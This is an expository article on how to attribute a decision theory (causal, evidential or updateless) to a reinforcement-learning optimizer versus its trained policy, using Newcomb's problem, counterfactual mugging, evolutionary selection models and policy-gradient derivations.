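# Attributing a decision theory to the training optimizer or to the trained policy

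## Two levels that choose: the optimizer and the policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial, error and reward. The program acts on a *policy*, which maps what it observes to an action or to a probability for each possible action. One run of the policy in its environment is an *episode*, and the total reward from that run is the *return*. Training alternates between running episodes and using an algorithm, the *training optimizer*, to change or replace the policy so that returns tend to rise.

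Two parts of this arrangement make choices, in a thin sense of the word. The trained policy settles which action follows which observation. The optimizer settles which policy there is. Neither has to deliberate: a lookup table counts as a policy, and an optimizer may do no more than keep whichever candidate scored highest. But each takes one option out of several, and that is enough to ask which decision theory it fits. (Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given goals and beliefs should choose.)

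The distinction between the levels usually makes no difference. In a maze, the best policy takes the best turn at every junction, so evaluating policies and evaluating turns lead to the same route. The distinction matters when the environment reacts to the policy itself and not only to the actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) illustrates this with autonomous cars. Suppose a car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers cannot tell which it chose. Careful days bring fewer accidents and only somewhat longer trips, so the data favour careful driving. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully, other drivers learn to expect it, cut in and refuse to yield, so trips grow much longer and part of the safety gain disappears. The data from the randomized days therefore give the correct value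 for a single careful day but overestimate the value of always driving carefully.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a policy-dependent environment is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person is offered a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a predictor whose past guesses were 99% correct.

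Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It should maximize E[U | do(a), o], where U is utility, o is what the agent has observed, and do(a) means setting the act to a from outside, with its usual causes cut off. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

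Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it, whether or not the act causes the outcome. The quantity to maximize is now E[U | a, o], an ordinary conditional expectation. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor expected it, so the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

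Under both CDT and EDT, a rational agent maximizes expected utility. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the theories differ in how one may divide up the possible states of the world before calculating it: EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires states that are causally independent of them. In Newcomb's problem, the state "the million is there" is causally independent of the agent's choice but not probabilistically independent of it.

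Neither formula ranks policies directly. A policy is *ex ante optimal* if it has the highest expected return, calculated before the agent has observed anything. In Newcomb's problem, the policy of taking one box earns $990,000 per episode on average and the policy of taking both earns $11,000, so one-boxing is ex ante optimal, as EDT also recommends. The two agree because the person sees nothing relevant before choosing, so the policy amounts to a single act. Anyone who could set the policy before the predictor made its guess would also have purely causal grounds for one-boxing, because the prediction depends on the policy. MacDermott and colleagues represent this by intervening on the decision rule that produces the act rather than on the act itself. In their causal graph, the prediction is downstream of the rule.

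One-boxers get rich and most two-boxers do not, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that counts against CDT. Its defenders reply that if a predictor pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, grants that this reply is consistent but finds it unsatisfying, because it will persuade only people who already accept CDT. Meacham also discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which agents who follow CDT end up richer. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win.

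A causal reasoner ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees in all ten bets and expects to finish $7 up. An evidential reasoner prefers the Red Sox whether it hears that the bet will win or lose, because a winning bet on them pays more ($2) and a losing bet costs less ($1). It therefore backs the weaker team all ten times and expects to finish $7 down. Here CDT chooses the ex ante optimal policy and EDT does not. Neither theory earns more in every case, so an optimizer that favours one-boxing is not necessarily evidential.

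### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

By the ex ante standard, the evidential bettor's mistake is to update on the announcement before choosing. The clearest case of conflict between updating on an observation and following the best policy is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega is asking for the $100, and the game will not be repeated.

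Once the agent knows how the coin fell, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, because no act can now bring about the $10,000 or be evidence that it is coming. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend refusing, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected return of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

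An agent is *updateless* if it follows the ex ante optimal policy even when, given what it has observed, another act now has higher expected utility. An updateless agent hands Omega the $100. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, which credits the idea to Wei Dai and Nesov, describes such theories as maximizing over mappings from sense inputs to actions. It says that in normal problems this gives the same result as updating one's beliefs first and then choosing an act. The word "updateless" can mislead, because an updateless agent may well act differently on heads and on tails. After seeing tails, it still includes the heads branch when it calculates expected utility.

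MacDermott and colleagues point out that an ordinary theory needs two changes to get there. The agent has to evaluate the decision rule instead of the act, and it has to stop conditioning on its observations. With only the first change, an agent that compared whole policies after the coin had landed would count only the tails branch and still refuse. Their example is a Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, in which the predictor puts a million dollars in one box if it expects the agent to take only that box *upon seeing it full*. CDT and EDT both recommend that an agent looking at a full box also take the extra thousand. Agents that would do so rarely see a full box, and they average about $11,000. An agent that leaves the thousand behind whenever it sees the million averages $990,010.

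The same theory can give different answers at the two levels. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a researcher who can perfectly predict a stock-trading program and has written a virus that will cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only when sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. But a designer who uses CDT earlier, to choose which program to build, will build one that refuses to pay, because the researcher won't release the virus against it. The designer corresponds roughly to a training optimizer, and the program to the policy.

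Meacham's term for the missing property is *self-recommending*. A decision rule has this property when the strategies its followers actually carry out are among those the rule ranks best, and neither CDT nor EDT has it in every case where one would like it to. The designer's advantage is also limited. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if the researcher's prediction is based on an old copy of the code, a causal reasoner sees no point in revising the program now, because the revision cannot affect that copy.

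Whether a policy is ex ante optimal depends on the prior. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If No-mega appears with probability p and Omega otherwise, the paying policy is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the refusing policy p × $10,000, so paying is ex ante optimal only while p is below about one third. In training, the mix of episodes serves as the prior. If the optimizer averages returns over a different mix, a different policy may have the highest average.

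Updatelessness also doesn't settle whether to reason causally or evidentially, as the twin prisoner's dilemma shows. Two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An evidential reasoner treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but a causal reasoner, even one who chooses a whole policy in advance, holds that this choice doesn't change the copy's policy. MacDermott and colleagues work out the verdicts below for three of the four problems, and the verdicts for counterfactual mugging follow from the calculations above.

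| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, full box | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | refuse | defect |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | refuse | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | pay | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | pay | cooperate |

The entry for updateless CDT in the last column depends on which change we imagine. If the two copies run on the same weights, an optimizer that changes the weights changes both players, so even a strictly causal account of the optimizer's choice would favour cooperation.

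### What it means to attribute a theory

The claim that a system "has" a decision theory can mean two things. On the *as-if* reading, the system's choices match the ones the theory recommends, however they come about. This reading fits Meacham's view that decision theory is an account of which acts to perform and leaves open how to reason one's way to them. On the *computational* reading, the system has to carry out the calculations the theory prescribes.

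A very simple learner can satisfy the as-if reading without a concept of evidence or any opinion about predictors. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers a learner that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and repeats the actions that high rewards have followed in similar problems. In Newcomb's problem, the million-dollar payouts have followed one-boxing, so the learner one-boxes. In general, it behaves as EDT recommends.

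The computational reading has further requirements, which depend on the theory. EDT, as MacDermott and colleagues describe it, requires only a model of which things are correlated. CDT requires a model of what would happen under interventions, and an updateless theory requires a model in which the agent's own decision rule is a variable. To say that a network computes CDT is to make a claim about its internal workings.

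We can distinguish decision theories by an agent's choices only where the theories recommend different ones. Someone who watched an agent only in Newcomb's problem could not tell EDT from either updateless theory, and someone who watched it only in mazes could not tell any of the theories apart. How reliable an as-if attribution is therefore depends on the range of problems in which the agent was observed. Claims about computation would in principle also settle untested cases, but they are harder to check, and a system's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice.

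Each reading can be applied to each level. Suppose an optimizer runs each candidate policy for a thousand episodes and keeps the one with the best average return. It chooses as if it cared about ex ante optimality. In a modest sense it also computes the relevant quantity, because the average estimates the policy's expected return, but it has no model of coins or predictors. Among policies, a lookup table whose only entry is "take one box" matches EDT in Newcomb's problem and computes nothing. If a language model writes out an argument about dominance and then takes both boxes, that is at least some evidence of causal computation.

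### How the question arose for learning systems

Early tests did not separate the optimizer from the policy. Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, put basic, unmodified reinforcement learners into versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and found that they learned the actions with maximum expected utility. CDT and EDT both maximize expected utility, so that description alone does not distinguish between them.

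In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asked how decision theories map onto AI designs, and studied agents that maximize a score from an overseer. The paper assumed that the agent already follows CDT or EDT, and left to future research which theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms. Oesterheld adds in a footnote that these algorithms usually choose policies, because an action's value depends on what the agent will do afterwards. This complicates the question, since choosing a policy ex ante sometimes gives a different result from choosing individual actions.

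Bell and colleagues then answered the question for one family, value-based learners, which estimate the value of individual actions and favour those with high estimates. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is *ratifiable*, meaning it takes only actions that are best given that the policy is in force. They contrast this with earlier work on learners that assign values directly to whole policies and end up with the one that has the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

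So the way training assigns credit partly determines a decision theory for the optimizer, but the policy's can differ from it, in either direction. For example, a search over whole policies can look updateless, in that it would keep a policy that pays Omega and drop one that refuses, and still produce a policy that reasons causally. The return doesn't record how a policy chose its actions, and if CDT never conflicts with the ex ante optimum in a training episode, causal reasoning doesn't lower the policy's return.

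In the reverse case, training credits single actions and reinforces whichever looks best with the rest of the policy held fixed, but the policy reasons evidentially or updatelessly. It may have learned this habit from human writing before this stage of training, and the habit may not last. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that training that credits single actions in this way made the language model Kimi K2.6 reason and answer more like a causal decision theorist, even on abstract questions.

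## Training that selects whole policies by their returns

In whole-policy selection, the optimizer starts with a set of candidate policies, often random ones, runs each for one or more episodes and records its average return. It then copies the candidates with high returns, deletes those with low returns, randomly alters some of the copies and repeats the cycle with the new set.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) specifies such a loop in full. The population has 10,000 agents. In each generation, the program pairs them at random 100 times to play a game and adds up what each agent earns. It then copies 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be chosen, and deletes 1%, with low earners more likely to be chosen. It also switches 0.1% to a randomly picked type.

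*Evolution strategies* apply the same idea to a single network with weights θ. The optimizer makes nearby policies by adding random noise εᵢ to the weights, runs each one to get its return Rᵢ, and moves θ a small step along the sum of Rᵢ × εᵢ. Noise that came with higher returns counts for more in the sum, so the step points roughly in the direction that raises expected return fastest. Neither procedure scores individual actions. A policy that makes an excellent move and then a terrible one gets a single number for both, whereas action-value learning would score each move separately.

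### Where the two levels cannot disagree

Since only the return counts, selection aims at the ex ante optimal policy. In an ordinary environment, that is also the policy an agent would arrive at by updating on each observation and then picking the best act. Take the simplest case, in which the policy π receives one observation o and then acts. The policy has no influence on which observation it gets, and the payoff depends only on the observation, the act and chance. The expected return is then

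Σ P(o) × E[U | o, π(o)], summed over all observations o.

Each observation contributes its own term to the sum, and what the policy does after one observation doesn't affect the other terms. The sum is therefore largest when the policy chooses, for each o, the act with the highest expected utility given o. CDT and EDT agree here too. Only the observation influences the act, so observing the act and intervening to set it give the same expected utility given o.

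Longer episodes need one more condition, *perfect recall*. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define an agent's experience as the sequence of situations it has recognized and acts it has taken. Recall is perfect if the agent has had the same experience at any two points it cannot tell apart. The probability of reaching a point is a product of chance probabilities and the probabilities of the agent's own earlier acts. With perfect recall, those acts contribute the same factor to every point where the agent might be, so the factor cancels when the agent calculates how likely it is to be at each one. Its beliefs then don't depend on its policy, so we can find the best last act for every possible experience, then the best second-to-last act given those, and so on back to the start. The resulting policy is ex ante optimal, and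 each of its acts is also best given the agent's beliefs when it acts.

*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) reports that the equivalence extends to some problems in which the agent forgets only its own earlier moves, but not to imperfect recall in general. The equivalence holds for most standard models in AI because they assume perfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, list Markov decision processes, the usual model of reinforcement learning, among the models that make this assumption.

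The only gap in the agreement concerns observations that never occur under a policy. They have probability zero, so the policy can respond to them in any way and remain ex ante optimal, and selection doesn't favor one response over another. For example, if a policy never enters the left half of a maze, the turns it would make there don't affect its return, however bad they are.

Where training does reach, the optimizer and the trained policy can differ in decision theory only if the memory condition or the separation between the terms fails. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate a failure of memory with a driver who wants the second exit from a highway but cannot tell the exits apart. The best plan the driver can make before setting out no longer looks best at an exit, although the driver has learned nothing unexpected. The separation fails in a policy-dependent environment, because what the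 policy would do after one observation changes its return after another. Bell and colleagues build this dependence into their *Newcomblike decision processes*, which are otherwise ordinary Markov decision processes.

Imperfect recall also makes the ex ante optimum hard to find. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the search is NP-hard, so no efficient method can exist for all cases unless P = NP. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a commercial solver that guarantees the global optimum failed on all but tiny problems. Methods that follow the gradient of the return handled much larger ones, but they can stop at a policy that no small change would improve. These are exactly the policies from which a causal reasoner would see no gain in deviating once. An optimizer that scores only whole policies can therefore still get stuck at one that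 satisfies CDT but falls short of the ex ante optimum.

### Counterfactual mugging under selection

Training on counterfactual mugging requires an environment that can play Omega's role. Each episode begins with a coin toss. On tails, the policy receives a request for $100 and either pays or refuses. On heads, the environment runs a copy of the policy on the same request, outside the episode, and adds $10,000 to the return if the copy pays.

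Always paying earns $4,950 per episode on average and refusing earns nothing, so a policy that pays with probability p has an expected return of $4,950 × p. This is highest at p = 1, so selection favours policies that always pay. In tails episodes, where the policy is asked to pay, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so an optimizer that scored candidates on those episodes alone would keep the policies that refuse. The optimizer looks updateless because it averages returns over heads and tails episodes before it discards any policies.

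Whether selection favors payers over refusers depends on how the optimizer uses returns to choose which policies survive. Suppose half the population are payers and half are refusers, and each policy plays one episode with its own coin toss. The payers who got heads, a quarter of the population, earn $10,000 each. The refusers earn nothing, and the payers who got tails, the remaining quarter, lose $100 each. An optimizer that keeps the top quarter keeps only payers. One that keeps the top half leaves the proportions unchanged, and one that keeps the top three quarters ends up with two refusers for every payer. Running more episodes per policy largely removes the problem. With up to 100 episodes, a payer earns less than a refuser only if every toss comes up tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten episodes.

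Whether policies share a coin toss also matters. If the environment tosses one coin per generation for the whole population, every policy that pays does worse than every policy that refuses when the coin lands tails. Strict enough selection then removes all the payers at once, so the optimizer has in effect updated on the coin.

A proposal for idealized reasoners has the same timing problem. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent chooses a policy using the beliefs it has after only a little computation, and the policy then specifies how to use the results of longer computation. The agent pays Omega if it chooses the policy before it can work out the "coin", which here is a hard mathematical fact. If it chooses later, it already knows the answer and refuses to pay, and if it chooses much earlier, its beliefs are too crude to be useful. The post calls the method a "dirty trick",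 partly because it doesn't specify when to choose.

The mix of training episodes acts as the prior. If a fraction q of episodes are heads episodes, always paying earns $10,000 × q − $100 × (1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is above 1/101. Selection therefore favours paying even if heads comes up in only 2% of episodes. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the usual calculation comes from. For a person facing Omega, it is a degree of belief held before hearing about the toss. In training, it is a frequency set by whoever builds the environment, regardless of what anyone believes. A designer who drops the heads episodes because the policy makes no move in them sets the prior for heads to zero, and training will then produce policies that refuse to pay. A fixed policy trained with a fair coin will keep paying after deployment even if heads never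 comes up there.

### Repeating what has worked

The learner in Oesterheld (2018) follows what psychologists call the law of effect, which means that it repeats what has worked. Over many similar problems, the average reward after act a, given observation o, approaches E[U | a, o], which is the quantity EDT maximizes. Oesterheld calls this result trivial to prove but finds it interesting because a learner can follow the law of effect without any counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are untestable, which can make decision theories look untestable too.

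The argument assumes that the past problems share the structure of the present one, that the learner has tried each act often enough for the averages to settle, and that the recorded reward includes whatever was in the opaque box. Its most delicate assumption is that the predictor foresaw the learner's trial acts as well as it will foresee the later ones. If the learner picks its trial acts with a randomizer that the predictor cannot foresee, the opaque box is full equally often with either act, so two-boxing averages $1,000 more and the learner two-boxes.

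Whole-policy selection applies the law of effect to policies instead of acts, which can reverse the choice that training favours. In the Yankees case, a learner that sorts its record by what the predictor announced learns to back the Red Sox, like the evidential bettor, and loses money. Policies of always backing the Yankees earn more over whole runs, so an optimizer that compares whole runs keeps them. In counterfactual mugging, a learner that uses only what followed past requests learns to refuse, because paying cost $100 and refusing cost nothing, while whole-policy selection favours paying. Oesterheld's result therefore carries over to whole-policy selection only as a claim about policies. The optimizer favours the policy whose adoption is the best news, even if some of that policy's acts are bad news at the time they are taken.

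### Selection among types of reasoner

Selection can also act on policies that calculate. Economists study this with the *indirect evolutionary approach*. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, uses it to ask whether concern for others' success can evolve. The model has an inner level, where each agent chooses by optimizing a subjective utility function, and an outer level, where evolution selects among agents according to how well they actually do.

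Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, match players at random from two populations, predictors and "predictees". There are two types of predictee, and both calculate expected utilities. Backtrackers take their own predictability into account. When they suppose that they choose differently, they suppose that the prediction was different too, so they take one box. The other type follows a "Disconnection Principle", ignores its own predictability and takes both boxes. The predictors observe a predictee's type and predict its choice from that. Given this predictability, evolution favours the backtrackers. Albert and Heiner show with an explicit causal analysis that the model needs no backward causation, because a predictee has its type before the prediction, and the type accounts for both the prediction and the choice.

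The predictors wouldn't have to be very accurate. With Nozick's amounts, if they identify the type correctly with probability r, a backtracker earns r × $1,000,000 on average and a two-boxer earns $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000. Backtrackers earn more on average when r exceeds 0.5005.

Topper simulated a comparable contest in which agents played the prisoner's dilemma. CDT agents competed with agents using *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Each agent scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and a lone cooperator 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The CDT agents always defected. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected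 otherwise. With equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and unconditional cooperators, Topper calculates first-generation average scores of 6.1 for CDT, 6.8 for FDT and 3.1 for the cooperators. FDT took over in the following generations.

The variations are more informative than the main result. When signals were right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents calculated that cooperation wasn't worth the risk, so they defected like the CDT agents and spread no faster. At around 65%, they began to outcompete the CDT agents. When CDT agents started with a large majority, FDT agents eventually took over only if mutation was switched on. Without mutation, CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

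So at 60% accuracy the population held two kinds of reasoner, and selection favoured neither because they acted alike. An agent that cooperated on seeing its own type's signal, without reasoning at all, would have earned as much as an FDT agent wherever the FDT agents did the same, so selection would not have favoured either of those. Both models explain how one-boxing and conditional cooperation spread among a few types chosen by the modellers. They are weak evidence that selection would produce the accompanying reasoning if a simpler rule were available. Oesterheld is similarly cautious and lists Albert and Heiner's paper only as "perhaps" bearing on which decision theory describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

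### When the predictor reads the seed

In Albert and Heiner's model, the predictor reads the policy that selection varies, as does a predictor that inspects a network's finished weights. Changing the policy therefore changes the prediction, so one-boxing policies both cause better outcomes and are evidence of them. An optimizer that favours these policies could be applying either causal or evidential decision theory to policies.

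Telling these apart requires a predictor that relies on something earlier. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor that bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. After the birth, CDT recommends a policy of two-boxing, since no policy adopted then can alter the DNA. In training, the counterpart of the DNA is the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights. Suppose the predictor reads the seed before training, and the seed also biases the policy that training ends with. Half the seeds are of kind A, and 90% of the runs that start from them end in one-boxing. The other half are of kind B, and 90% of those runs end in two-boxing. The predictor fills the opaque box for A and leaves it empty for B. A thousand runs would then turn out as follows.

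| Seed | Final policy | Runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one box | 450 | $1,000,000 |
| A | both boxes | 50 | $1,001,000 |
| B | one box | 50 | $0 |
| B | both boxes | 450 | $1,000 |

An optimizer that pools all the runs and compares average returns by final policy gets $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. It favours one-boxing on evidential grounds, because a one-boxing policy is a sign of an A seed. An evolution strategy working inside a single run favours two-boxing. It perturbs the weights while the seed, and hence the content of the box, stays fixed, so every perturbation towards two-boxing raises the return by up to $1,000, whichever seed the run started from. This optimizer evaluates policies causally, because it changes the policy and measures the effect.

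Scoring whole policies doesn't guarantee that the trained policy pays in counterfactual mugging. If Omega predicted by running the current policy, both optimizers would favour paying. If Omega predicted from the seed instead, an optimizer that perturbs the weights would favour refusing, because the $10,000 would no longer depend on the weights.

If the optimizer acted on the pooled comparison and forced every future run to one-box, the predictor would still fill half the boxes, and the average would be $500,000, against $501,000 for forcing every run to two-box. A causal decision theorist will therefore call the comparison a mistake, but this is a weak objection to EDT. Once the optimizer dictates the final policy, the policy no longer carries any information about the seed. An evidential reasoner who knew this would stop using the old averages, which depended on that correlation, and would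 prefer two-boxing as well.

Actual selection procedures fall somewhere in between. If the optimizer keeps the top half of the thousand runs, the share of one-boxers rises from 50% to 90%. If it keeps only the top fifty, every survivor two-boxes. A cut to the top half also leaves only runs with A seeds. If their copies inherit those seeds and the predictor reads them again, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead from then on, so selection favors one-boxing only while the candidates' seeds differ.

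### Can a process without beliefs have a decision theory?

A training loop that copies high-scoring policies has no beliefs for a decision theory to work from, so calling it evidential or updateless may seem a category mistake. This objection succeeds against the computational reading.

The as-if reading is harder to dismiss, because we can use it to predict which policies training will favour. If we describe an optimizer as maximizing ex ante expected return with the episode mix as its prior, we should expect it to switch from payers to refusers when heads episodes fall below one in 101. If we describe it as causal about policies, we should expect it to favour two-boxing when the predictor reads the seed. These predictions can be correct even if the training loop has no beliefs, as long as returns follow the right probabilities.

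This description does not fit every optimizer. The optimizer that kept the top three quarters of policies after one episode each discarded payers, even though they had the higher expected return. Its choices depended on how each policy ranked among the others, which neither CDT nor EDT recommends when applied to the returns. The claim that selection is updateless is therefore too general, though it is true of optimizers that average returns over enough independent episodes before discarding any policies.

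An as-if description also doesn't show that what selection favours is rational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions, and defends CDT against the objection that one-boxers end up richer. In the table of seeds, most of the one-boxers got rich because they started from an A seed, and given that seed they would have done slightly better by taking both boxes. The return is the sum of what the seed provided and what the decision added, and an optimizer that receives only the sum will credit the policy with both.

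A final limitation is that a selection loop ranks policies only on problems they have run in, whereas a decision theory also specifies what to choose in problems nobody has ever faced. If an optimizer has tested its candidates only in mazes, their returns don't depend on whether they would pay Omega. A policy that would pay may then survive over one that would refuse, or the reverse, by chance or because that disposition happens to correlate with skill in mazes.

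## Training that credits single actions

An episode may contain thousands of actions, and a single return doesn't show which of them helped. Most reinforcement learning therefore uses *action-level credit*, in which the optimizer estimates how good individual actions are and makes the better ones more likely. This leads to the same policies as whole-policy selection in an ordinary environment, usually more easily, but it can lead to the opposite policy in a policy-dependent environment.

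### How an action earns credit

*Q-learning* keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the optimizer adds the reward r to the best estimate for the next state s′ and moves the entry part of the way towards that total:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

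The maximum is over the next actions a′, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the rule with three squares in a row, a reward of 1 for leaving at the lower end, γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The first episode gives the final move a value of 1. The second gives the move before it 0.9, and the third gives the move before that 0.81, so credit spreads backwards from the reward.

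*SARSA* replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action that the policy takes next. Both methods need a rule for turning values into choices. An *ε-greedy* policy usually takes the action with the highest value, but tries another a small fraction ε of the time. A *softmax* policy gives every action some probability and favours those with higher values, and a temperature parameter sets how random the choice is.

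*Policy gradient* methods directly adjust the action probabilities π(a | s), which a network with weights θ produces. After an episode, for each recorded action, the optimizer moves θ in the direction that raises the action's log-probability, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. According to the policy gradient theorem, these updates average to the gradient of expected return. The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't depend on the policy.

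### The missing term in Newcomb's problem

Bell and colleagues drop this assumption. Their Newcomblike decision process has states, actions and a discount factor, like an ordinary Markov decision process, but its transition function T(s, a, π) and reward function R(s, a, s′, π) take the policy as an extra input. The next state and the reward can therefore depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as on the action it takes.

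In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The policy takes one box with probability p. The predictor reads the policy and fills the opaque box with probability p, independently of the action that the agent then draws. The expected rewards are:

- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 5 + 10p
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

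Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever p is, yet the policy's return, 5 + 5p, rises from 5 for always two-boxing to 10 for always one-boxing. The product rule splits the derivative, +5, into two terms. Raising the probability of one-boxing while the prediction stays fixed contributes 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. Raising the chance of a full box while the action probabilities stay fixed contributes +10, because a full box is worth 10 more whichever action the agent takes.

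The usual policy gradient estimator includes only the −5. To check this, let a single weight θ set p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Raising θ changes the log-probability of one-boxing at rate 1 − p and that of two-boxing at rate −p. Multiplying each rate by the expected reward and by the probability of the action gives the average step:

p × (1 − p) × 10p − (1 − p) × p × (5 + 10p) = −5p(1 − p)

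The true slope of the return in θ is +5p(1 − p), so training moves the policy in the wrong direction. At p = 0.9, the policy averages 9.5 per episode. In its records, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 14, because the opaque box is full equally often with either action. The optimizer therefore makes two-boxing more likely, the predictor fills the box less often, and the average return falls towards 5. Q-learning also moves towards two-boxing, because its table entries track 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing.

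*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula. The full gradient contains the classical term, which credits actions, plus one term for how the policy shifts the environment's transitions and another for how it shifts the rewards. In Newcomb's problem, the +10 is the reward-shift term. Calculating either extra term requires information about how the environment would respond to slightly different weights, which episodes run under one fixed policy don't contain.

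### Episodes without an action

In counterfactual mugging, the missing term is much larger. In the training setup described earlier, a policy that pays with probability p has an expected return of $4,950p. The derivative is +$4,950, the sum of −$50 from payments on tails and +$5,000 from rewards on heads.

In heads episodes the policy takes no action, because the environment runs the copy outside the episode. The estimator therefore has no log-probability to multiply by the $10,000, and these episodes contribute nothing to the step. In tails episodes, the reward is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. The average step in θ is therefore −$50 × p(1 − p), and the policy learns to refuse. A Q-learner also learns to refuse, for the same reason.

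Two common features of training leave this result unchanged. To reduce noise, optimizers often subtract a baseline, such as the average return, before crediting an action. If the baseline includes heads episodes, it rises with p, but it is the same for paying and refusing, so it cannot change which looks better. Putting many coin tosses into one episode doesn't change the result either if Omega reads the policy's probabilities, because later heads rewards then follow payments and refusals equally often and only add noise. But if Omega bases its prediction on the policy's earlier answers in the same episode, paying now does cause later rewards. Both kinds of learner can learn this like any other delayed effect, provided that they credit actions with later rewards and Q-learning's state includes the earlier answers.

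### What the predictor tracks and what the log records

The answer in Newcomb's problem reverses if the predictor predicts the action drawn rather than the probability of drawing it. If it is right with probability q, one-boxing earns 10q and two-boxing earns 5q + 15(1 − q) = 15 − 10q, so one-boxing is better when q exceeds 0.75. Bell and colleagues note that this version, which is closer to the usual philosophical one, is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the expected reward depends only on the action. With q = 1, the average policy gradient step is +5p(1 − p), which is the true slope.

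A policy's expected return is still 5 + 5p when q = 1, so selecting whole policies would treat the two predictors alike. Crediting single actions, however, leads to two-boxing with one predictor and one-boxing with the other.

This explains why the results of the early experiments in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* differed from Bell and colleagues' analysis. The simulated predictor had a fixed accuracy, and the payoffs again put the threshold at 0.75. Over 50 runs of 10,000 steps each, SARSA learned the counterpart of one-boxing when accuracy was high and of two-boxing when it was low. Near 0.75, it chose roughly at random.

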